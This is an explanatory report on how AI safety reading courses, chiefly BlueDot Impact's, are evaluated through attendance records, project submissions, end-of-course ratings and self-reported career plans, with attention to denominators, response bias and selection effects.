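# Evaluating the outcomes of AI safety reading courses: surveys, completion records and career tracking

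## What AI safety reading courses are and what their organizers try to change

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research or law and policy. An AI safety reading course introduces people to this field. Over several sessions, a small group reads set texts, many of them research papers and blog posts, and discusses them with a facilitator. Most courses are free, run online, and fit around a job or a degree. They are too short to teach machine learning or international relations from scratch, so they give an overview of the problems, who works on them, and where a newcomer might join in.

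Organizers run the courses to get more people working on AI safety, and philanthropic funders support them for much the same reason. Evaluating a course therefore means asking whether the people who took it went on to do useful work they would not otherwise have done.

### From application to certificate

The best-known organizer is BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England. Most of its participants start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They can take the course over five weeks or five days.

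People apply in writing, and BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of the applications. Li-Lian Ang explained in BlueDot Impact's April 2026 post *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* that an impressive CV does not make up for a three-word answer. Staff look for people who are already applying for roles, building things, writing or talking to people in the field, and Ang told readers to ask themselves whether they would act on the course within six months. The reading list is free online. A place on the course adds the discussions, an alumni community, and programmes such as individual advice and grants.

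Staff then sort accepted applicants into cohorts, the small groups that meet for discussion. BlueDot Impact groups people mainly by when they are free, with around eight in each cohort. In 2021, the Cambridge organizers also ranked people by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning experience and career stage, so that members of a cohort would have similar backgrounds.

For each unit, participants spend about three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call. In an account BlueDot Impact published in August 2026, one facilitator describes how they run these calls. Participants write what they learned and what still puzzles them in a shared document, ideally before the call, and spend the first minutes commenting on each other's notes. Later they split into pairs or small groups, where each explains a topic the others have not prepared. The facilitator drops in on the groups,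 cuts off long speeches, and asks anyone who has not done the reading to come to another session.

BlueDot Impact's *Policies* require participants to attend every week, but they may join another cohort in a week when they cannot make their usual time. An evaluator who checked only the register of each participant's usual cohort would therefore undercount attendance.

Many courses end with a project, such as a small experiment or a policy paper. BlueDot Impact used to add a four-week project phase to its courses. After its *Technical AI Safety* course, participants now apply separately for a Project Sprint, which the organization lists as 30 hours of work with weekly mentoring.

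Courses have set different requirements for their certificates, so a count of certificates is hard to interpret without knowing those requirements. Participants in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course*, an older twelve-week format, received the certificate after the taught weeks and before the project. Participants in its 2025 *AI Governance Fast-Track* had to attend all five discussions and complete the set independent work to receive one.

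### How the courses grew

Before 2021, the Cambridge reading group had no syllabus. People read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and left, so regular members kept explaining the same ideas to new arrivals. In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, later a founder of BlueDot Impact, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to write a curriculum.

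Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried out the course between January and March 2021, in two cohorts of five. That summer EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, opened the course to applicants online. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money. The organizers had expected about 50 applications and received more than 200. They accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators for seven weeks of discussion and an optional project.

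One of the organizers, Bernardi, in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, recalled that he had planned to continue his research alongside the courses until demand for them took over. He and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a foundation. Announcing the new organization, BlueDot Impact gave its purpose as increasing the number of people who work on pressing problems in an informed way. It expected that many able people were already interested and needed support to change careers. By early 2023, according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the alignment course had settled into eight weeks of discussion and four of project work, at about four hours a week. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

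The courses have since become shorter and much more frequent. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in the first course of 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It also lists monthly courses from 2025 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026. The organization now has 20 staff and has raised $71 million. In November 2026 it was taking applications for four courses on AGI strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity, each taking 25 to 40 hours.

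BlueDot Impact reports on its AGI Strategy page that it has trained 12,000 people and has over 10,000 alumni. It doesn't define "trained" or "alumni", so readers can't tell whether someone who left after two sessions is counted. The 10,000 on its "About us" page also includes people who took biosecurity courses.

Other organizers run similar courses. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. AI Safety Collab (2025) coordinates local groups that teach a shared course, and *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) announced a shorter version for January 2026. Any group may also reuse BlueDot Impact's materials under its own name. BlueDot Impact asks these groups to email it the number of people who finished, but they don't have to (*Running versions of our courses*, 2026). In a review of its work in 2023,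 BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula, so a fair number of people have taken some version of the course without appearing in its records.

| Course | Organizer | Length | Reading and discussion | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety programme, summer 2021 | EA Cambridge | 7 weeks, then optional 4-week project | about 2 h + 1.5 h a week | about 5 |
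| Alignment course, February–April 2023 | BlueDot Impact | 8 weeks, then 4-week project | about 4 h a week in all | small groups |
| AI Safety Collab, August–October 2025 | AI Safety Collab | 8 weeks, then optional 4-week project | not stated | not stated |
| AI Safety Collab, January–March 2026 | ENAIS and colleagues | orientation week and 4 weeks | not stated | 5–10 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, spring 2026 | MIT AI Alignment | 8 weeks | weekly meeting only | small sections |
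| AGI Strategy, current | BlueDot Impact | 5 weeks or 5 days | 3 h + 2 h a unit | about 8 |
| Technical AI Safety, current | BlueDot Impact | 6 weeks or 6 days | 2–3 h + 2 h a unit | about 8 |

Even a single course changes between rounds. BlueDot Impact once listed its governance course at 25 hours, and its *Frontier AI Governance* course now takes 40. Results from one year may therefore come from a rather different course than the one offered the next.

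### The chain of intended effects

Organizers expect a course to work through a series of steps. A person applies and gets a place, attends, comes to understand the field and want to work in it, takes a next step such as a fellowship, gets a job, and does useful work that eventually makes AI less dangerous. Each step requires different data to evaluate, and less data is available for the later steps.

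Application forms show who applied and whom the organizers accepted. Platform records show who attended, but at the start of 2023 BlueDot Impact did not track attendance and did not know whether participants did the reading. By the end of that year, it had built its own video-call system, which logs who joins, and a course website where participants tick off each text they say they have read.

Organizers can assess knowledge and motivation through exercises, projects, interviews and questionnaires. Much of this evidence consists of participants' own reports of what they learned or now plan to do. Ratings of the readings or the facilitator are even less direct evidence, since people can enjoy a discussion and learn little from it.

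The next steps BlueDot Impact has in mind for its technical participants include research fellowships, safety teams at AI companies, government policy work and founding new organizations. Organizers can ask about these in follow-up surveys. To track jobs, they count the alumni they find working on AI safety at a given date, as BlueDot Impact did for its 2022 course. But BlueDot Impact also scouts for promising participants during the course, introduces them to hiring managers and gives some of them grants, so the count alone cannot separate the effects of the reading and discussion from those of an introduction or a grant.

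A job in the field is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the person's work may be poor or may not even help. Some early critics of the Cambridge course feared that it would inspire people to build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organizers replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety. They later added that the release of ChatGPT had made AGI so widely known that a course could draw little extra attention to it. This reasonably answers the concern about publicity, but it doesn't show what any particular alumnus contributes. The closest thing to evidence of that is the judgement of funders and other experts who know the work.

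AI safety reading courses aim to reduce risk from AI, but surveys, completion records and career tracking don't measure that reduction. Jones (2024), in *Why we run our AI safety courses*, told BlueDot Impact's participants that a 1% chance of an event killing a billion people amounts to 10 million expected deaths. By that arithmetic, work that removed a thousandth of the risk would save 10,000 lives in expectation, but no survey or career count could detect the change in risk.

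### Four terms and an invented example

Suppose 200 people apply to a course. The organizers admit 80, all of whom start, and 50 finish. A year later the organizers survey all 80, and 40 reply. Ten of those 40 have jobs in AI safety, and all ten finished the course. The organizers then look up the 40 who did not reply and find that none of them has such a job.

The *denominator* is the group a percentage is taken of. If 200 people apply to a course, 80 start, 50 finish and 40 reply to a survey, then ten people who get jobs are 5% of applicants, 12.5% of starters, 20% of finishers and 25% of respondents. All four figures are correct, so readers learn very little from a percentage unless the organizer names the group. BlueDot Impact currently advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. It names the group, but doesn't say how it found out what graduates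 were doing or which roles qualify.

The *response rate* is the share of people sent a survey who answer it, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the organizers had not looked up the other 40, they might have assumed that these participants did as well as those who answered, and estimated the total number of jobs at 20. That assumption can be wrong because people with good news are often more willing to share it.

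The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people without the course. If six of the ten would have found their jobs anyway, the course produced four jobs, or 5 percentage points among the 80 starters. In practice, nobody can observe how many would have. Some early sceptics of the Cambridge course argued that serious people would work through the source material on their own. Its organizers answered that a syllabus saves such people a lot of time and helps them find the right texts. Both may be right. In that case, part of the course's effect is that people enter the field sooner, and anyone who counts them on a single date can easily mistake an earlier start for an extra person.

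*Selection bias* is the part of a difference in outcomes that comes from who took the course. Suppose 12.5% of participants have jobs in AI safety, compared with three (2.5%) of the 120 people the organizers rejected. If 7.5% of the participants would have had such jobs without the course, because the organizers picked likelier candidates, then selection accounts for half of the 10-percentage-point gap. The same bias can arise at BlueDot Impact, whose staff favour applicants who are already looking for roles and intend to act within six months.

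### What organizers measure in place of impact

In its review of the AI Alignment course that began in June 2024, BlueDot Impact wrote that it runs the course to increase the number of people with the motivation, skills and context to have a positive impact on important problems, and that measuring this directly is "very difficult". It added that even if it knew exactly what graduates achieved and how much the course had helped, the answer would come slowly, because many graduates need further training before they can do much for the field.

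They therefore chose proxies that they could measure within a single round and assumed to be good signs, all else being equal. For recruitment, the proxy was the number of people accepted, provided the bar for admission stayed the same. For the readings, it was participants' ratings, provided the readings still met the learning objectives. For the taught weeks, they used attendance and how well participants felt they understood the material, and for the project phase, the number and quality of submissions. BlueDot Impact said it also had a separate internal project to get closer to measuring what it cared about.

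This list is sensible for a team trying to improve its next round, but its items come early in the chain and depend heavily on the provisos. BlueDot Impact added an extra session to the June 2024 course, which made it a week longer, and the staff thought this had probably lowered attendance. Because they used attendance as a proxy, the change counted against the course even if the people who stayed learned more.

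## Attendance, completion and project records

Organizers have recorded attendance for longer than any other proxy, though for years they did it badly. On the Cambridge organizers' summer 2021 course, about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) attended at least 75% of the discussions, or six of the seven. This count is probably rough, because the organizers relied on facilitators to fill in a form after each session and not all of them did. It also obscures large differences between cohorts, some of which thrived while a few dwindled to nothing.

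The 2022 alignment course has no attendance figure. The organizers offered places to 342 people, but facilitators mostly ignored the attendance form, so nobody knew who had come to which session. For the next alignment round, in early 2023, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) gives 44% as BlueDot Impact's best estimate of attendance at the last taught session. The first round with confirmed data was a biosecurity course on pandemics in October 2023, which BlueDot Impact ran as a pilot for 100 professionals, and 62% attended the last taught session.

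In March 2024, by Jones's count, 74% of alignment participants attended the last taught session. BlueDot Impact later put the March figure at 71%, without explaining the change, and reported 67% for June 2024. It labelled both figures as attendance at session 8, but session 8 in March was the first project meeting, which only 54% attended. Attendance therefore fell by either four or seven percentage points from March to June, depending on which March figure is right.

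The March records only weakly support BlueDot Impact's suggestion that the extra week caused this drop. Attendance that spring went from 75% at the sixth session to 74% at the seventh, so adding a week late in a course seems to lower attendance by about one percentage point. Differences between the two groups of participants, or chance, could account for the rest. Neither review gives the number of participants alongside its percentages, so chance is hard to rule out.

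| Round | Starting group | Taught sessions | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety, summer 2021 | 168 accepted | 71% attended at least six of seven | no figure |
| Alignment, 2022 | 342 offered places | no reliable record | no figure |
| Alignment, early 2023 | participants | 44% attended the last (estimate) | 17% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | about 100 participants | 62% attended the last | 25% |
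| Alignment, March 2024 | participants | 74% attended the last (later given as 71%) | 36% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | participants | 67% attended the last | 50% |

BlueDot Impact has trained far more people since then, but the figures on its website are headcounts. Neither BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists posts from early in the year, nor its blog archive up to November contains a title announcing a review of attendance. A current rate would be hard to compare with the 2024 ones because the five-day format gives people much less time to drop out.

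Other organizers publish more about their requirements than their results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, offered a certificate to people who attended the taught weeks and submitted something from a project. Its page doesn't give the share of participants who met these requirements. A participant's *Reflections on Lens Academy* describes a six-week course that pairs people up to check each week that the other has done the reading. The writer finished the course and found this surprisingly effective, but one person's account isn't evidence of how many others finished. For university groups, the obvious source of completion data would be the voluntary reports that local organizers send to BlueDot Impact.

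### How the definition moves the rate

The March 2024 alignment course is the best documented, and it shows how much a completion rate depends on what counts as completion. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) covers whether people attended their first meeting, and *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) covers drop-outs and absences. Together with the attendance figures above, these retrospectives give seven possible answers to the question of how many people stayed.

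| Standard, March 2024 alignment course | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Reached the first meeting | 93% of those who confirmed a place |
| Did not drop out | 83% |
| Attended the last taught session | 74% |
| Attended the first project meeting | 54% |
| Attended the last project meeting | 39% |
| Submitted a project | 36% |
| Missed at most one session | about 30% |

An organizer could quote 83% or 30% for the same people without saying anything false.

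Attendance results depend as much on who is counted as on the standard used. Undergraduates in this round attended 5.9 sessions on average, and professionals attended 7.6. If we leave out people who never came to a session, the averages rise to 7.6 and 8.5, and the gap between the two groups falls from 1.7 sessions to 0.9. We can calculate from these averages that about 22% of undergraduates and 11% of professionals never attended. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from the higher share of undergraduates who never started.

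Those shares are hard to reconcile with the 93% who reached the first meeting. Perhaps Jones averaged over everyone accepted, including people who never confirmed a place, or did not count the first meeting as a session. Either would be reasonable, but even figures from the same round may therefore have different denominators.

Absence records can overstate how much participants missed, because BlueDot Impact recorded an absence even when someone made up the session with another cohort. Participants made 1,052 requests to switch cohorts during the course, so the 30% recorded as missing at most one session probably excludes some people who covered nearly every week.

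Organizers can also change a rate by removing participants. In March 2024, BlueDot Impact began removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Excluding these people from the denominator raises the attendance rate even though nobody has attended more. If they are still counted, the rule can only lower later attendance, because some of them might have come back. Jones found that a software bug had caused the system to remove some people it should have kept, and that it may also have kept some it should have removed.

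Disbanding small cohorts and merging their members can also hide dropout. Suppose two groups of eight each lose half their members, and staff merge those who remain. The facilitator of the merged group sees eight people on the call and a full register, although half of the original sixteen have left. Merging can also drive people away, because it changes their meeting time and breaks up a group they know. In June 2024, BlueDot Impact disbanded one cohort with little warning and without offering its members the chance to continue. BlueDot later thought this was probably a mistake.

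Certificates add further thresholds. March 2024 participants could earn one by attending almost all the taught sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. BlueDot Impact settled on these criteria late, after participants asked. For the October 2024 round, its teaching brand, AI Safety Fundamentals, promised the certificate on its *AI Alignment Course* page to people who submitted a project. Under that rule, only about 36% of the March participants could have qualified.

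Some organizers give participants a financial incentive to meet the completion requirement. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes TARA, which is a technical training programme with 14 in-person sessions rather than a reading course. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars, and the organizers returned 165 dollars to those who attended ten sessions and completed a project. People who finish under those terms may be no more interested in the subject than people who drop out of a free course.

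### Project submissions

The share of alignment participants who submitted a project rose from 17% in early 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. The first increase is hard to interpret because the project phase had changed. According to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024), the 2023 projects leaned towards career planning, and staff had organized that phase poorly. By 2024 they wanted participants to do actual research, which was probably a harder task.

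March and June 2024 are easier to compare. In June, half of the participants submitted a project, and judges rated 56% of the submissions high-quality, so 28% of all participants (0.50 × 0.56) submitted a high-quality project. For March, the same calculation gives 15% (0.36 × 0.42).

Out of every 100 participants in the March round, 36 submitted projects, of which 15 were high-quality and 21 were not. In June, 50 out of every 100 submitted projects, of which 28 were high-quality and 22 were not. Nearly all of the growth was in high-quality projects, which we would not expect if BlueDot Impact had only pushed more people to submit something.

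Judging standards may have changed in June, the first round for which BlueDot Impact formally recruited judges instead of relying on staff, facilitators and contacts. The March figure may also be slightly low, because late projects were still arriving when Jones published it. He expected them to add one to three percentage points. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the near doubling, although the new judges could account for a fair part of it.

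The cause of the improvement is less clear. In March, BlueDot Impact reshuffled the cohorts before the project phase so that people with similar projects could work together. Attendance fell from 74% at the last taught session to 54% at the first project meeting. Facilitators complained that the old groups had bonded and that the new ones were much less engaged. In June, staff kept the cohorts together, and the drop was considerably smaller. But they also introduced templates for proposals and write-ups, more explicit weekly goals, firmer requirements for peer feedback, and examples of good projects. Because these changes were made at the same time, the records can't show which of them helped.

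BlueDot Impact separately examined whether feedback on project proposals helped. Staff commented on some proposals and not on others, suggesting how to narrow the scope or make the work more original. *Is proposal feedback helpful* found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the share of projects that participants submitted or the share that judges rated high-quality. Comparing projects within one round avoids many of the problems of comparing March with June, provided that staff did not choose to comment on the proposals that most needed help.

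### Attendance, learning and careers

These records are useful to a team that runs the same course several times. Staff could link the 20-point drop in March 2024 to a specific week and a specific decision, which they could reverse. Attendance is also a fairly direct measure of accountability, which many June participants named as the main benefit of the project meetings.

Attendance records are much weaker evidence of learning, since people can sit through a call without having opened the reading. The tick boxes on BlueDot Impact's course website were supposed to record who had done the reading, but in March 2024 the site sometimes lost the ticks and participants' answers to exercises. Participants began to keep their answers in private documents, where staff couldn't see them. The records suggest that each optional text rarely had more than 20 readers, but Jones suspected that some people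 read them without ticking the box.

Attendance and submission records can also understate how much relevant work participants did. During the March project weeks, several participants met their facilitator one to one instead of joining the group, and others skipped meetings to work on their projects. Some participants in senior roles submitted nothing because their jobs already involved similar work. One person in national security did a relevant project at work but could not share it.

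Course completion may be an unreliable early sign of a career in AI safety. In March 2024, PhD students had the highest rate of high-quality projects, at 27%, while postdocs and professors had the lowest, at 6%. The gap more likely reflects PhD students' flexible schedules and experience writing up small research projects than an equally large difference in how likely the groups are to do useful work in the field.

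### The comparison with open online courses

Bernardi has written that the completion rate of the AI safety courses was closer to 80%, compared with around 20% for massive open online courses such as those on Coursera. In the same piece, he gave BlueDot Impact's average completion rate as about 75%.

The published records don't support an average as high as Bernardi's 80%. Of the five rounds with a figure, only March 2024 comes close, at 74%, and the others range from 44% to 71%. Counting only the people who reached the first meeting can produce Bernardi's number, though. If 93% of participants reached the first meeting and 74% attended the last taught session, then about 80% of those who started were still there at the end, assuming both percentages refer to the same group. Counted this way, 80% is fair for a good round but too high for a typical one.

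The 20% figure may be too high for open courses. Jones cites completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses and 1–8% for twelve-week ones, and adds that newer studies suggest the rates fell between 2012 and 2019. If Jones's figures are right, the reading courses compare even better with open courses than Bernardi claimed.

But completion rates for open courses and reading courses start from different groups of people. Anyone can enrol in an open course with a few clicks, and many people do so to watch one lecture. Participants in a reading course have applied, been selected and, in recent rounds, submitted their weekly availability. Suppose that 1,000 people enrol in an open course, 200 of them intend to finish, and 80 of those 200 are the only people who do. The completion rate is 8% among everyone who enrolled but 40% among those who intended to finish. The second rate is the one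 to compare with a reading course's, but Bernardi and Jones both use the first.

We can also adjust the reading course's completion rate by counting everyone who applied. In 2021, the Cambridge organizers received about 260 applications, so the 120 people who attended most of the discussions were about 46% of applicants. This overcorrects, because it includes some 90 people the organizers turned away. Even so, 46% is well above the rates that Jones and Bernardi give for open courses, which suggests that rejecting applicants does not explain the whole gap. The adjustment doesn't account for the fact that people who fill in an application are already more committed than people who click a button to enroll.

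The standard for completion also differs. Completing an open course usually means passing graded work, whereas most of the reading-course figures count attendance on a call. Project submission is closer to graded work, and the alignment courses had submission rates of 17%, 36% and 50%. The 17%, from the early 2023 round, is below Bernardi's 20% for open courses, even though that round screened its applicants.

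University tutorials may be a better benchmark, since universities select their students too. Jones puts typical tutorial attendance at 30–60%, with wide variation. Attendance at the last taught session of the 2024 alignment courses was higher, at 67–74%, even though nobody needed the course for a degree. I expect a weekly call with a small group to keep people going who would have abandoned the same readings alone, but the gap of 55 to 60 percentage points between Bernardi's figures greatly overestimates that effect.

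## End-of-course ratings

After the summer 2021 course, the Cambridge organizers asked participants to rate it and its parts out of 10. The highest average was for how likely they were to promote the course to a friend or colleague interested in learning more about AI safety. The standard deviations in the table measure how much the answers varied around each average.

| Summer 2021 course | Average out of 10 | Standard deviation |
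|---|---|---|
| Willingness to recommend | 8.51 | 1.30 |
| Facilitator | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 | 1.32 |
| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
| Capstone project | 6.55 | 2.52 |
| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

Respondents were more willing to recommend the course than to praise any single part of it. There were few alternatives to recommend in 2021, and the question's wording probably also helped, because someone who had decided that AI safety was not for them could still recommend the course to a curious friend.

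The lower averages also need careful interpretation. Most of the poor ratings for the capstone project came from people who had not completed one, so the 6.55 average is a poor measure of how those who did complete one rated it. Participants often skipped the exercises because facilitators never brought them up in the discussions, so the questions themselves may have been fine.

### The missing half

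Only 83 of the 168 accepted participants (49%) filled in the form, and their average for willingness to recommend was 8.51. If the other 85 would have given an average of 6, the average for everyone would be (83 × 8.51 + 85 × 6) / 168, or about 7.2. With half the answers missing, each point of difference between the two groups' averages changes the overall average by about half a point.

The usual margin of error doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the sample were random, and these 83 people chose to answer. With a standard deviation of 1.30, the margin for 83 answers is about 0.3 points either way.

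An average of 6 is probably too low for the participants who did not fill in the form. About 120 people attended regularly, so at least 37 of them did not respond. If those 37 liked the course as much as the respondents did, and the 48 people who attended less would have averaged 6, the overall average would be 7.8. The true average is unknown, but between 7 and 8.5 seems a fair guess.

People who drop out of a course are the least likely to answer its final survey. By then they may have stopped reading the organizers' emails, or feel they saw too little of the course to judge it. Someone who left because the discussions were dull also has little reason to spend ten minutes helping to improve them. The high average rating for facilitators probably underrepresents members of the 2021 cohorts that collapsed.

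University course evaluations can also miss students who drop out. *Putting the Questions First* (2023) describes an online animal ethics course at the University of Vienna that switched to a reading-heavy format. That semester, 44% of the students who had registered for the exam withdrew, compared with 25% and 29% in two earlier years. Only students who took the exam received the evaluation, so any who withdrew because of the reading load could not say so in it.

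Even among people who stay enrolled, those who answer surveys differ from those who don't. In *Prevalence of financial and social challenges and their associations with major satisfaction* (2026), a survey of animal and dairy science students, respondents had an average grade of 3.47 out of 4 and non-respondents 3.02. At one large European university, an average of 45% of a course's students filled in its evaluation, and the scores were higher than they would have been if everyone had answered. Adjusting for grades did not remove the bias, because most of it came from differences the university had no record of.

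### Paying people to answer

Courses can get more survey responses by withholding money until participants respond. The Center for AI Safety did this in 2022 with ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme for about 100 students, most of them undergraduates. The programme paid a stipend of up to $4,500 and was far more intensive than a reading course, with programming assignments and a workload of 30 to 40 hours a week.

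Woodside, who managed the programme, gave graduates two surveys. The first was anonymous and asked for their opinions. To receive their final stipend, graduates had to give their names in the second and confirm that they had completed the first. The organizers could therefore require responses while keeping them anonymous. All 63 graduates responded.

The 41 students who dropped out received no final stipend and did not take part in this survey. The response rate was 61% of everyone who graduated or dropped out, only 12 percentage points higher than the Cambridge figure. Woodside acknowledged that the sample favoured graduates. Eight of the dropouts had found the content harder or more time-consuming than they expected, and a survey of graduates is bound to understate that complaint.

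Woodside also asked dropouts for feedback separately and found it "fairly similar" to the feedback overall, although many of them wished the workload had been lower. This is some evidence that the graduates' views were not wildly unrepresentative. A count of the dropouts who replied, and their ratings alongside those of the graduates, would make it stronger.

Requiring students to answer a survey can also produce careless responses. *Voluntary vs. compulsory student evaluation of clerkships* (2018) compared voluntary and compulsory surveys of medical students about their clinical placements. Making the survey compulsory raised the response rate but did not change the ratings or make them more reliable, and 32.6% of the compulsory responses showed signs of inattention. The unchanged ratings suggest that students who finish a course but ignore its survey may not be especially unhappy. The finding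 doesn't show what dropouts think, which is a larger concern for a reading course.

An easier improvement would be to ask everyone for a rating after the second session, while most of them are still attending, and to send a short form to people when they leave the course. Organizers could then publish separate average ratings and response rates for finishers and dropouts.

### Whether ratings track learning

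Even if every participant responded, organizers would need to know whether people learn more from courses they rate highly. Researchers have studied this for decades at universities, where student ratings can affect which instructors get promoted.

The best design uses a large course split into many sections, each with a different instructor but the same outline and final exam. Students rate their instructor before the exam, and researchers check whether sections with higher average ratings also have higher average exam scores. They express the result as a correlation, which is 1 if scores rise with ratings in a perfect linear relationship and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

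An influential 1981 review put the correlation between ratings and exam scores at 0.43, and universities have relied on that figure ever since. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed the earlier work and then did their own meta-analysis of 97 studies. Their first estimate was 0.23. But most of the studies covered ten course sections or fewer, and small studies often produce large correlations by chance. Journals are also more likely to publish a striking result than a null one. When Uttl and colleagues adjusted for the inflated results of small studies, the correlation fell to 0.12, so ratings accounted for only about 1% of the variation in exam scores.

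Students in most of these studies were not assigned to sections at random, so a section that happens to attract able students may do well in the exam and also rate its instructor highly. In the 34 studies that controlled for ability or prior knowledge, the correlation was 0.16 before the adjustment for small studies and −0.06 after it, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07. Uttl and colleagues concluded that students do not learn more from highly rated professors. The data do not rule out a weak relationship, but they are hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.43 that universities had relied on.

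Higher ratings may even go with worse learning over a longer period. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviewed studies that measured learning twice, and found that students of highly rated teachers did better than other students on tests at the end of the course but worse in related courses afterwards. Kornell and Hausman suggested that some teachers make a course difficult in ways that annoy students at the time but help them later. This explanation is speculative, but it should worry anyone who runs a reading course in the hope that participants will go on to do research.

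Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, agreed with Uttl and colleagues after an observational study. Graf (2023), in *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)*, replied to a later article by Uttl, arguing that effective teaching can mean good test results, engaged students or satisfied students, and that today's universities put satisfaction first. That may be a reasonable defence of ratings for a university with fee-paying students to please, but it is much less useful to a funder that pays for a free course because it wants more people working on AI safety.

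In reading courses, these findings apply most directly to facilitator ratings, because facilitators, like the instructors in the studies, teach the same material to different groups. The findings are less informative about ratings of the readings, and they don't show that a course everyone hates teaches as much as one everyone enjoys. People can also leave a voluntary course much more easily than a degree, so enjoyment may matter more because it keeps them from dropping out.

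BlueDot Impact is unusually well placed to test whether cohorts that rate their facilitator highly also learn more. Its many cohorts follow the same syllabus, and it groups people by availability, which is closer to random assignment than the grouping at most universities. In June 2024, it added self-marked comprehension exercises. If it replaced these with a short test marked by staff, it could compare each cohort's score with its rating of the facilitator. About 190 cohorts would give it an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. At eight people per cohort, that is roughly 1,500 participants, fewer than half the number it trained in 2024.

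### Ratings as a guide to revision

Ratings are still useful. Uttl and colleagues call it uncontroversial to use them as feedback for teachers, and Kornell and Hausman do not want universities to abandon them. Someone revising a course mostly needs to know where people got stuck or bored, and participants are a good source for that.

In March 2024, participants in BlueDot Impact's alignment course rated individual readings out of 5 on the course website. Jones reported that 91% of the core resources averaged above 4, with an overall average of 4.35 from 6,118 ratings. Far fewer people than that submitted ratings, since each participant could rate dozens of items. Because people could rate a text when they read it, the data can include ratings from participants who later dropped out and never saw a final survey.

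Nearly everything scored above 4, so the few lower scores are the most useful. The two lowest averages, both 3.7, went to an article about the chipmaker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Staff dropped the Nvidia article and put out a call for better introductions to interpretability.

The ratings alone would not have shown what was wrong. About equal numbers of the very low ratings came from people who found a text too easy and people who found it too hard, and one participant gave most of the rest. Another participant gave a text one star for its usefulness to them at that moment, but added that it was good advice and belonged in the course.

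In the June 2024 round, the session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest resource ratings of the course, but participants also complained about it most in the end-of-course feedback. Several found the readings very tricky, and more than one suggested spreading them over two weeks. Opinion was similarly split in March, when some of the less technical cohorts struggled with the topic while many other participants named it as a favourite.

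An average can hide a disagreement like this. If 80 people give a session 5 and 20 give it 3, it averages 4.6, even though a fifth of them had a poor week. People who gave up on a paper halfway may not have rated it. The interpretability session also came sixth in the course, after some of the less committed participants had left, which would raise any late session's ratings relative to an early one's. Going by the ratings alone, staff would have left the session as it was. The complaints are a good reason to offer an easier route through it and keep the hard papers for those who want them.

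Session 2, on what AI alignment is, had the lowest ratings in June and was the only session whose resources did not average above 4. Its early place in the course may explain part of the gap, but BlueDot Impact staff also judged that its learning objectives were unclear and poorly met. Some facilitators felt that the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. BlueDot Impact planned substantial changes for October.

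High ratings did not guarantee a topic's place in the course, either. Every resource in the new fifth session averaged above 4, yet staff considered cutting one of its subjects, AI control, which covers ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. They considered this because later sessions did not build on it, good readings were scarce, and people could learn it fairly easily afterwards. Participants are poorly placed to decide whether to cut a topic, since they don't know what else could have filled the time.

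Some of the most useful feedback came from observation and comments rather than numerical ratings. In March, staff had some cohorts meet before the others and watched how the activities went. In one activity, participants took positions on a series of statements but agreed too much for a good discussion, so staff tried different statements over the rest of the week. Jones also noticed from session recordings and comments that small cohorts wanted more whole-group discussion, while large ones wanted more time in breakout rooms. These preferences might have cancelled out in an average across all cohorts.

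By 2024, participants also had a reason to do the exercises, which had the lowest rating in 2021. They researched a topic for an exercise and then taught it to someone else in the session, who was relying on them to explain it. Participants repeatedly named this as one of their favourite activities.

End-of-course surveys can still miss a serious problem. BlueDot Impact sent its March 2024 survey and a reminder to everyone it had accepted, including people who had dropped out early. Technical problems with the course website came up in 16% of responses, but only 2% mentioned the reshuffling of cohorts, even though attendance dropped sharply when it happened. Jones doesn't give the number of responses. The question was open-ended, so people mentioned only what came to mind, and those who had left because of the reshuffle were probably among the least likely to reply.

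## Self-reported changes in knowledge, skill and career plans

On the form that collected the 2021 ratings, participants also estimated how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5% before the course to 68.0% after it. If those estimates were accurate, about 56 of the 83 respondents would pursue such careers, compared with about 48 based on the estimates for before the course.

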